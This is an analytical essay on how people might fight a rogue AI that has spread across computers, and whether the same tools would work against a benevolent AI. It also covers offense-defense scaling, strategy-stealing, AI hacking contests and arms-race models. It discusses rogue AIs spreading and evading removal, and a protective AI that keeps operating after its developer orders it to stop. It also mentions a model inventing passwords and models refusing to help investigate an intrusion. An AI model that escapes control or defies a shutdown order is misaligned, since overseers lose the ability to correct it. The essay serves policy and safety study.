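Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI that people might release after a rogue AI had spread. Both would have little or no freedom to choose their own goals.

He calls one kind "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. In this analogy, the rogue AI is a new species taking over a habitat, the world's computers, and people respond by introducing a pest that eats the same food. The vermin would copy themselves onto every machine they could reach and use up its computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI.

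The vermin would need to break into computers. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume that people could build this ability by then, since the rogue AI would already have it. The vermin would also have to adapt to unfamiliar machines faster than the rogue AI could learn to remove them, and he is much less sure that they could. A capable rogue AI might wipe them out, or secure its own machines before they arrived.

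If the vermin succeeded, people would want to get rid of them afterwards. Vermeer suggests a built-in kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Leaving it out would make the vermin harder for the rogue AI to defeat, but also harder for their makers to remove. He considers the switch optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up. That is reasonable if the alternative is a catastrophe for humanity. In a lesser emergency, a program that nobody can remove and that slows every computer it reaches could be worse than the original problem.

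The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would enter the machines that the rogue AI had infected and delete it. Like the vermin, it would have to be good at breaking into computers. It would also have to defeat an adaptive opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no AI could do both. The rogue AI might move on while the hunter waited for permission to take each step, but letting the hunter act freely could leave its makers with two AIs out of control. People could assign another AI to watch the hunter, but the restrictions might make the hunter too weak to win.

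The hunter might have much more computing power than a rogue AI. A government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered devices and fight their defences to keep it. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions, provided that more computing power makes the hunter more capable. The Go experiments only partly support him, since extra computing power did not protect KataGo from the ring attack.

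Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than nuclear explosions or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. Nobody has built either kind for this purpose. ECHOTRIBBLE's planned agents resemble the hunter in that they are meant to copy themselves, search for a target and remove it with little supervision. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that rogue agents able to sustain themselves could be extremely difficult to detect and counter, though it treats this danger as more speculative than people deliberately using such agents.

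Vermeer wants governments to plan together before a crisis because quick action by one country is very unlikely to be enough. RAND has also run exercises on how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Whether the same tools would work against a benevolent AI

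Cutting the power stops an AI whatever its goals are, and a program built to find and delete AIs will delete whatever its makers tell it to look for. If a ministry had such a program, it could use it against an AI that protects hospitals by changing little more than the description of the target.

Some attacks would be easier against a benevolent AI than against a rogue one. A civilian AI has a known developer and usually a known location, so a defense ministry could start with a court order or a missile strike and might not need an AI to hunt it. The developer may also have trained the AI to accept a shutdown ordered by someone with the authority to do so. And a benevolent AI might refuse to break into its attacker's computers, even if that were the quickest way to stop the attack.

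Other attacks on a civilian AI would be harder. An AI hunting a rogue AI has a big advantage because the rogue has to steal its computing power, but a civilian AI runs on chips that its developer owns or rents. A civilian AI also has engineers who can restore its backups, warn other networks, and replace a damaged model with a clean copy. If the target were a rogue AI that had spread around the world, those engineers would be helping the hunter. The ministry might still win by concentrating its forces on one network, but it could not count on having more computing power than its opponent.

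The damage to bystanders would also be harder to justify. Digital vermin would slow hospitals' computers as well as the AI that protects the hospitals. Doctors might accept that for a few days to prevent human extinction, but they probably wouldn't accept it to help a ministry win a war against their own city.

The ministry could believe that it was fighting a rogue AI. By Vermeer's definition it would be wrong, because the AI in the example does what its developer wants and remains under the developer's control. But if the developer gave in to the ministry and ordered the AI to stand down, and the AI kept guarding the hospitals because patients would die if it stopped, it would count as rogue however good its reasons were. It would be operating outside human control and against its developer's intentions.

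## Whether a benevolent AI could defend itself and others

The AI that guards the hospitals and power stations can succeed without defeating the ministry if it keeps the ministry's hackers out, or keeps the hospitals running while engineers repair the damage. Some people think this kind of defence will usually work because well-meaning people will have the better AI.

### More good people with better AI

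Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made this argument several times. An early version, written half in jest, appeared in a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because it could devote all its resources to the fight while the general AI was also trying to take over the world.

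Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a serious version of this argument on 22 June 2023, before a public debate in Toronto on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The Hub, a Canadian news site, asked him about people who want to do harm with AI. He replied that good people far outnumber them, have plenty of money and "will have more powerful AI". In the debate he said that "there's many more good guys who can use the same, more powerful AI", infonews.ca reported. By March 2024 he was calling the contest "my smart AI police against your rogue AI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expected breakthroughs to spread so fast that nobody would get far ahead, and called military organisations "way behind" in AI.

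The 2016 version relies on specialisation, which both sides can use. The programs that beat KataGo at Go were specialised attackers. A ministry could train an AI solely to disable the hospitals' guard, while the guard also has to let doctors and suppliers through all day. Muehlhauser assumed that LeCun was joking about the narrow AI, but objected to his describing the dangerous AI as malevolent. He wrote that the people LeCun was answering worry about AIs that harm people as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Such an AI may do a lot of damage before anyone thinks of acting against it.

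The argument that far more people want hospitals to work than want them to fail works fairly well against criminals. LeCun could point to social networks, which rely heavily on AI to remove terrorist propaganda. The argument works less well against a defence ministry, which has taxes to spend and contracts with the companies that make the best AI. Its employees mostly believe they are on the right side, and in LeCun's comparison it would think of itself as the police. Breakthroughs that spread quickly would also help whoever is behind, and LeCun says the military is behind.

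Having more people and money is also less useful if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, because a small attacker can then keep a much larger defender busy.

### What happens as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what a defender has spent can change as both sides spend more. People often treat this ratio as fixed, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, $6 million should beat $2 million. But half a border wall gives little protection because an army can go round it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium. Cost was a significant reason, and Germany took advantage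 of the gap when it invaded.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in hacking. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers and users do not know about. Suppose a system contains N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

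The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. For a system with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker spends the same | Zero-days if the attacker spends twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

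When the attacker and defender both spend little on finding flaws, they seldom find the same ones. The attacker can then use almost everything it finds, so more spending by both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker can find few that the defender has missed, and more spending by both sides helps the defender.

An attacker that doubles its effort gains nine more zero-days when the defender has found 10 flaws, but only one more when the defender has found 90. However large the attacker is, it cannot hold more zero-days than there are flaws the defender has missed. A small AI that found nearly every flaw could therefore hold out against a much larger one, and this is a better reason for optimism than the number of good people in the world.

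The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every point of attack, and on a fully covered point being safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails the first condition, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in one another's way. It could also fail the second. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and 100 produce ten. If both sides keep spending more, hospitals' computers could become safer from hackers while power stations become easier to bomb.

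The model of hacking also assumes that no new flaws appear. Real software changes all the time, so the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers add them. A third assumption is that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides search with similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The hospitals' AI might therefore be safer against a ministry that rents the same model than against one with a very different system.

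Two models are less favorable to the defender. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the defender can start with an advantage, meaning that a unit of defensive AI does more good than a unit of offensive AI does harm. But the more the defender invests, the more the attacker gains by eroding that investment, so the advantage can disappear. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attackers and defenders of the financial system whose abilities grow over time. It finds that the attackers' advantage in causing the worst, system-wide losses compounds, and that only safeguards built into the system beforehand reduce the irreversible part of the danger.

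The results differ partly because Garfinkel and Dafoe treat defence as fixing vulnerabilities in a system that otherwise stays the same. An AI guard is also software, with vulnerabilities of its own and perhaps the passwords to the whole network, so adding one can fix 50 vulnerabilities but introduce a serious new one.

In some fields a better AI may not help the defender much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of protein structure prediction, where even a very capable AI may not easily find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker model.

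### When one failure is enough

Suppose the AI guards 100 hospitals and each has a 1% chance of a serious break-in in a given month. The chance that all 100 get through the month without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the AI halves the risk at each hospital to 0.5%, the chance rises to 61%. To reach 95%, it would have to cut the risk at each hospital to about 0.05%, a twentieth of the original figure.

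This calculation assumes that break-ins are independent, meaning that a break-in at one hospital does not change the chance of a break-in at another, which is seldom quite true. An intruder may find passwords at one hospital that work at the next, and hospitals that run the same software, or copies of the same AI guard, share its flaws. In the extreme case, all 100 hospitals hold in 99% of months and all fail in the other 1%. The average loss is still one hospital a month, but a country can usually cope with losing one hospital and may not cope with losing all of them at once.

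A defender could succeed in every field but one and still lose, if winning in that one field is enough for an attacker to take over the world. Barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem" in a July 2025 post for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They suggest that making an incredibly deadly bioweapon might be enough for a takeover. The theorem is really a definition and a warning, because it does not show that any such field exists.

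They recommend layers of defence, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If the attacker makes one attempt at each of the 100 hospitals, there is about a 90% chance that all of them hold. This calculation again assumes that the layers fail independently. Three copies of the same AI, each checking the others' work, may give little more protection than one layer.

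### Rules that bind only one side

Barten and Martin also think that a defensive AI would have to obey the law. Its owners are people or companies that courts can punish, so it could not spread to other people's servers or pay for help with stolen money, as a hostile AI might. They conclude that LeCun's good AI might not be allowed to stop the bad one. Without permission from the hostile AI's owner, perhaps only a police AI could act, and only if the hostile AI was breaking the law. If an AI could take over without doing anything illegal, nobody would have the right to stop it in time.

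Obeying the law has advantages too. A lawful defender may be able to raise money openly, hire staff, and get help from the authorities and the public. For example, a hospital will give a security company it trusts the passwords that a criminal would have to steal. Barten and Martin leave open whether these advantages outweigh the restrictions.

Their attacker is breaking the law, but a ministry may have the law on its side, at least at home. It can get a court order, or its government can change the rules. If the developer is in the ministry's own country, obeying the law could mean switching off the AI that guards the hospitals. If the developer is in the country under attack, its own government could give the AI much more legal freedom by taking it over, though the AI would then probably become a military one.

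Safety testing can also slow a defender down. Suppose a civilian developer tests each new model for three months before using it, while a military uses its own at once. If the two sides progress equally fast, the civilian side will always defend with a model three months old. Safeguards can also hinder the response to an attack, as they did when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its intruder.

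LeCun reasonably answers part of this by comparing AI to jet engines, which took decades to refine. He says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". Some safety work does make an AI more useful. An AI that reports only working passwords is both safer and better at hacking than one that makes passwords up, as Claude did for its users in 2025. Safety work puts an AI at a disadvantage mainly when it makes the AI refuse or wait. A military that skipped all testing would save time, but it might find out during an attack that its AI did not work.

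A benevolent AI may also refuse to use its rival's methods. It might not cut off electricity to the ministry's capital to stop the attack, even if it could, because that city also has hospitals. This refusal gives the ministry one less thing to fear, but it also gives other countries and companies a reason to trust the AI with their own networks. That trust could help more than the threat would in a long conflict, but may be of little use if the hospitals under attack have only a week.

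### Whether people can copy a winning strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano examines a more careful argument for optimism. Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people should keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits this reasoning to Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher.

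The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources have an equivalent strategy. For example, if the AI gets rich by inventing better batteries, people with AIs of their own can do the same.

Christiano discusses several ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people might not manage to build an AI that is both aligned with them and as capable as the hostile one. They would then lose despite controlling most of the computers, because they could not think of the same plans. People also need clean air and a steady supply of food, while an AI needs neither, so a hostile AI could threaten to ruin the planet for them and they could not make an equivalent threat.

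*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* divides the possible failures into two groups. People may be unable to understand the rival's strategy, or they may understand it but be unable to carry it out. The paper compares the first case to a hedge fund that expects to keep 90% of the wealth by copying its competitors. The plan fails if the competitors keep their methods secret, as hedge funds generally do.

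A benevolent AI may also refuse to use a strategy that it could carry out. If the ministry can win by threatening civilians, a benevolent AI cannot do the same and remain benevolent. It may find another way to make the ministry stop, such as publishing the threat, but that may not work as well.

The argument also favours whoever has more resources in the particular contest. People as a whole may have 99% of the world's computing power, while the ministry has most of what is in use in the fight over one city. The ministry can copy good ideas too. Even if the assumption holds, it protects only people's overall share of influence over the future. They can keep 99% of the world's resources and still lose a particular hospital, or the city where the war began.

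### A good defender could also attack

LeCun's narrow AI was supposed to be a specialist, harmless to everyone except its target. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post, argues that such a specialist would not be enough. To protect people indefinitely, a defensive AI would need broadly all the abilities of the AIs it defends against, though perhaps at a different level. In the post's example, security officers have to be able to shoot, as terrorists do, and also need skills in tracking suspects that terrorists can do without. Hackers and security engineers likewise need the same understanding of software, and either could do the other's job if their motives changed.

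If this is right, a weak AI cannot protect people from a strong one for long. An AI that could protect a whole country's networks could also break into most of them, so both the country's people and its neighbours would have to trust its goals. Jervis saw the same problem in the British navy.

The post admits that it does not argue its thesis well, and it offers a good objection. An attacker has to show that one flaw exists, while a defender has to show that none does. A defender can sometimes do this without finding individual flaws by using formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in certain ways. An AI that was excellent at such proofs could make a network much safer even if it had no experience of hacking. It would be closer to Jervis's window bars, which only protect, than to his navy, which can also attack.

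But a proof covers only what somebody has thought to specify. It can show that a program never gives out records without the right password, but it cannot stop a nurse from telling the password to a convincing caller. LeCun thinks AI can help here too, because he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that screens messages and is at least as clever as the AI trying to deceive them. This would help only if the nurse had such an assistant and the deception came in a message rather than a phone call.

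Tools that search for software flaws are harder to limit to defence than proofs are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, points out that software for detecting vulnerabilities may also help criminals find ways in. Developing AI for defence can therefore also speed up attacks and shift the balance between attack and defence unpredictably. Policymakers have to judge whether each tool makes people safer overall, and according to the survey, how to steer the balance towards safety is an open question.

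Even a purely defensive tool can endanger others. The Course Correct, a blog, imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls against two neighbours. One neighbour owns biological weapons but has never used them because the disease would spread back across the border. The walls make that much less likely, so the neighbour could now use the weapons. Similarly, an AI that made one country's power stations impossible to hack could leave its government freer to attack other countries' power stations. An AI that wants to protect people in general would have to consider whom its protection emboldens.

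### AIs attacking and defending in live contests

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI attack and defence in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical computers with deliberate flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full administrator access to their team's computer, while the attackers had only their target's address.

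Of the 46 teams, 54.3% fixed at least one flaw in their own computer and 28.3% broke into their opponent's. But the first figure includes defenders who damaged the services they were protecting, which in a hospital could be as bad as a break-in. Only 23.9% of teams fixed a flaw and kept everything running throughout, and 15.2% also kept the attackers out, including teams whose attackers never found a way in. Chance could explain the difference between either of these lower figures and the attackers' 28.3%.

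Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws, usually because neither side captured anything and both kept their services running. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's computer.

Balassone and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the view that AI favours attackers. It is evidence against a large advantage for attackers, at least with that model and a 15-minute limit. But 46 teams are too few to establish that the two sides are equal. By the strictest measure, attackers succeeded almost twice as often as defenders, and a larger experiment might confirm that gap. The researchers also urge defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind, and some of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. The matches didn't test how a small AI would do against a larger one, since both teams used the same model.

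The same matches can support either side, depending on what counts as a successful defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a similar point about the whole debate. Some people use "offense-defense balance" to mean how tempting it is to attack, while others mean how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. The paper concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because people should try to shift it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for a government choosing which research to fund, but it is less help in deciding whether the hospitals' AI can survive until the end of the month.

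### Defenders who do not install the fixes

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but a hospital may take weeks to install the fix. It may have to test the new software first, or wait for a night when it can switch off the computer that runs the scanner.

Many organisations are slow even without such good reasons. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. The paper contrasts such "trailing-edge organizations" with companies like Google, which has used AI to find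 a flaw in a widely used database program and fix it before release.

They argue that neglecting security has been a reasonable gamble for many firms. Skilled hackers are scarce and can often earn a good living honestly, so there have been more vulnerable companies than people to attack them. AI makes each attack cheaper. For illustration, if an attack costs $10,000 in skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average, a criminal will leave the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same company becomes worth attacking. AI would also help attackers exploit flaws sooner, so firms would have to install fixes faster than careful companies do today.

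The survey shows how firms behaved before most of them had AI to help with security, and Murphy and Stone did no experiment. An AI that installs updates by itself could help the slowest firms most, because they have the most updates left to install. But someone has to buy it, give it access and let it restart machines, and Murphy and Stone find that firms tend to spend heavily on security only after a successful attack.

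A ministry does not need an attack to make a profit, so having little money never protected the hospitals from it. Cheaper attacks matter because they let the ministry attack every clinic in the city, including the small ones that once weren't worth an expert's time. The civilian AI may be better than the ministry's at finding flaws and still fail to protect the clinics, because 30 of them have not read its emails about those flaws.

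A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a strong new AI system before anyone else. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this temporarily increases the defender's effort but not the attacker's. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber ability, so the lead might last roughly that long against an attacker who has to wait for a free model. Defenders have no lead against a ministry that gets the new system on the same day or has a better one of its own. A hospital that takes a year to install a fix would lose the benefit of a six-month lead.

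## How competing builders drive each other on

A developer that gives hospitals a better AI than the defence ministry's has to keep improving it, because the ministry will try to catch up. Each improvement gives the ministry a stronger opponent and another reason to spend money on its own AI. Both sides could end up building far more than either wanted, long before either attacks.

### Richardson's equations

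Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model has two sides that react to each other:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the amounts of arms on the two sides, t is time, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those amounts change. The letters k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the high cost of a side's existing arms slows further growth. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", and *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* calls them "internal brakes". The letters g and h represent grievances or ambitions that make a side arm even if the other has no arms, and a negative value represents goodwill.

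The amounts stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

If ab is greater than kl, the two sides move towards these amounts wherever they start. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) interpret this condition as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

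Suppose that a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1. Then kl is 0.25, which is less than ab at 1, and both sides settle at 2. Without any fear of each other they would settle at 1, so half of their arms are a response to the other side. If k and l rise to 1.5, kl is 2.25, which is more than ab, and both sides' arms grow without limit. With time in years and both sides starting from nothing, each has about 22 after five years and 295 after ten.

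Goodwill doesn't always prevent a race. If k and l stay at 1.5 but g and h are −1, two sides that start with 1 each will disarm, while two that start with 3 each will race without limit. So the builders of two benevolent AIs could still race, despite their goodwill toward each other, if they began with enough power to frighten each other.

The condition depends on the product kl, so one calm side is enough to keep a race within bounds, however nervous the other is. A purely defensive AI, like Jervis's window bars, might keep the ministry calm, but a ministry that wants to get past its defences has a reason to react to improvements in them as well as to weapons.

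More rivals make an arms race harder to contain. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them would be stable alone. For example, if fatigue is 1 and each country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6, the arms levels of any two countries stabilize. With three, each country reacts to two rivals for a total of 1.2, which is more than the fatigue of 1, so their arms grow without limit.

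Richardson also assumed that each side reacts at once. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building, and find that a long enough delay destroys a stable balance. In the stable example above, the limit is π/3 years, or just over 12 months. With a longer delay, each side buys in response to old figures, overshoots, cuts back too late and then overshoots by more. If AI made everything in the example happen ten times faster, the limit would fall to about five weeks, which is less time than many purchases take to approve. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible beyond the limit, even if both sides want it. Their mathematics doesn't support that conclusion, because wild swings in spending are not the same as war, and, as Smith points out, even an unlimited race could end in bankruptcy instead.

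The historical evidence for the model is weak. Richardson found that the spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, as his equations would predict for an unstable race. But spending can also grow exponentially because of arms manufacturers and officials at home, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson's model is more useful for working out what would make a race unstable than for predicting how much anyone will spend.

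### If AI makes its own growth cheaper

AI might reduce fatigue by helping to design better AI, so that each further improvement costs less. The following extension of Richardson's model is the author's own, and no data support its numbers.

If k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, as in the stable example, but a and b both fall to 0.8, the two sides settle at about 3.3 instead of 2. If a and b fall to 0.6, the sides settle at 10, and at 0.5 or below they never settle. Growth has then become so easy that the same level of fear drives an unlimited race, without either side becoming more hostile.

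In practice, fatigue would probably fall as the AI improved. One way to write this is a = 1/(1 + cx) and b = 1/(1 + cy), where c measures how much each unit of AI helps to build the next. If c is 0.05 and the two sides start equal, they settle at about 2.6 if they start below 15.4 and race without limit if they start above it. If c is 0.1, they race without limit wherever they start. So a rivalry could look stable for years and then escalate without limit after one large purchase or technical advance.

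Smith describes a related argument about weapons in general, made by the economists Brito and Intriligator. They argue that Richardson's approach stops working when each addition to a side's strength makes the next one easier. A race may then have several possible resting points, and the leader tends to become more dominant. The side that is behind has a reason to compete in some other way, such as terrorism. A ministry that could not catch up in AI might put its money into missiles instead.

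Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that self-improvement would give a lasting lead. They argue that technical progress usually brings diminishing returns, and that AI would still need chips, factories and electricity. Better software can make a chip more useful, but it doesn't remove these physical needs. In the extended model, fatigue could therefore stop falling before it reached 0.5.

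### Two games

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory models people who do think, with each side choosing its best response to what it expects the other to do.

Suppose that sides A and B can each hold back or race. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is what the outcome is worth to A and the second is what it is worth to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

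| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Builders A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and each gets a payoff of 1, when each would have got 10 if both had held back. Promises to hold back don't help unless something makes the builders keep them.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone:

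| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each side will hold back if it trusts the other and race if it doesn't. The numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma. The paper's printed table swaps the two outcomes in which only one side races, which contradicts its description of the game, so the table above swaps them back.

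The two tables differ only in the value of racing while the other side holds back, which is 12 in one and 2 in the other. A side is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather win than see both hold back, and in a stag hunt if it has the opposite preference.

A little trust can be enough in a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better if p is more than about 11%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections would not have to be perfect. But the threshold is higher when joint restraint is worth less. If it were worth only 3 to each side instead of 10, each would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

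Katzke and Futerman also show why a country might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose American officials think that if they build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad. They will build it, since 10% is less than 20%. If they thought the chance of losing control was 25%, they would wait. Both figures are guesses, and officials who want to build the AI may guess too low a chance of losing control.

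A ministry fighting a war would probably want the only powerful AI, while a developer with good aims might prefer that nobody build one yet. In that case, the ministry races whatever the developer does, and the developer races too if it knows this. One side that prefers winning is therefore enough to start a race in this game, whereas in Richardson's model one calm side can contain a race.

### Trading safety for speed

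A race can also change what the sides build. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

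A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

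| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity always reduces the danger, and fewer teams usually do. Surprisingly, knowing where the teams stand can increase it. If a team has no idea where anyone stands, cutting safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, and makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk.

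If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. With enmity at 1, the runner-up would give up almost all its safety to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams and a µ of 2, the lead is too small for full safety three-quarters of the time. Armstrong and colleagues find that total ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. They also find that sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, if enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill.

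Suppose a civilian project with good aims plans to take every precaution, then learns that the ministry's project is just behind it. In the model, it would cut its precautions to stay ahead. Its good aims could even make this worse. A developer that cares about the people in a threatened city may regard the ministry's success as a catastrophe, which is what high enmity means. To prevent that, it may accept more risk, including the risk that its own AI harms those people.

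Merging the two projects would remove the race. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) expected the US military to eventually confiscate such a project from a company like Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. The combined team would have no rival to beat and no reason to skimp on safety. But in the model, an AI that works counts as a success for its owner, whatever the owner uses it for. A safe AI that picks targets without an officer checking them may be what the developer wanted to prevent.

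The model assumes a single finish line and doesn't let a team catch up by working harder or copying its rival. It also assumes that safety work only holds a team back, although testing can make an AI work better. Still, armed forces do sometimes give up safety for speed. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes how the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because it was under pressure to keep to schedule. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the lack of testing, so militaries can skip safety tests even without a rival close behind.

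### For and against racing

People who want the United States to race usually argue that holding back would not make others do the same. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They mostly agreed that the US military would not try to prevent very advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

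In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added that the United States should seek a large lead so that it could use some of that lead to make AI safe. The Armstrong model gives this some support, since in the model a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions. A careful team that drops out also leaves the race to teams that may be less careful, much as Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon to buy from someone else.

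But trying to extend a lead can help rivals. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 without revealing much about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

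A government with a large lead might also choose not to use the extra time for safety work. According to Arbel and Tokson, Hegseth has said that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that the first country with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. If so, a rival about to lose has a strong motive to attack before the leader finishes its project. The leader could avoid this by keeping the project secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide. A rival might wait if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

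They also argue that only very fast progress would give a decisive advantage, because slower progress would let others keep up. Fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the AI, and losing control of an AI is most dangerous when it can defeat any army. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country. They could use it to stage a coup, so a race meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

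This is a good reply to people who accept all of those assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a gradual military or economic advantage, because much of the argument depends on that advantage being decisive. It also treats a country as one rational player. The danger of a coup would not deter a leader who expected to end up in charge, and officials who don't believe that AI could escape control will see a prisoner's dilemma rather than the stag hunt Katzke and Futerman describe.

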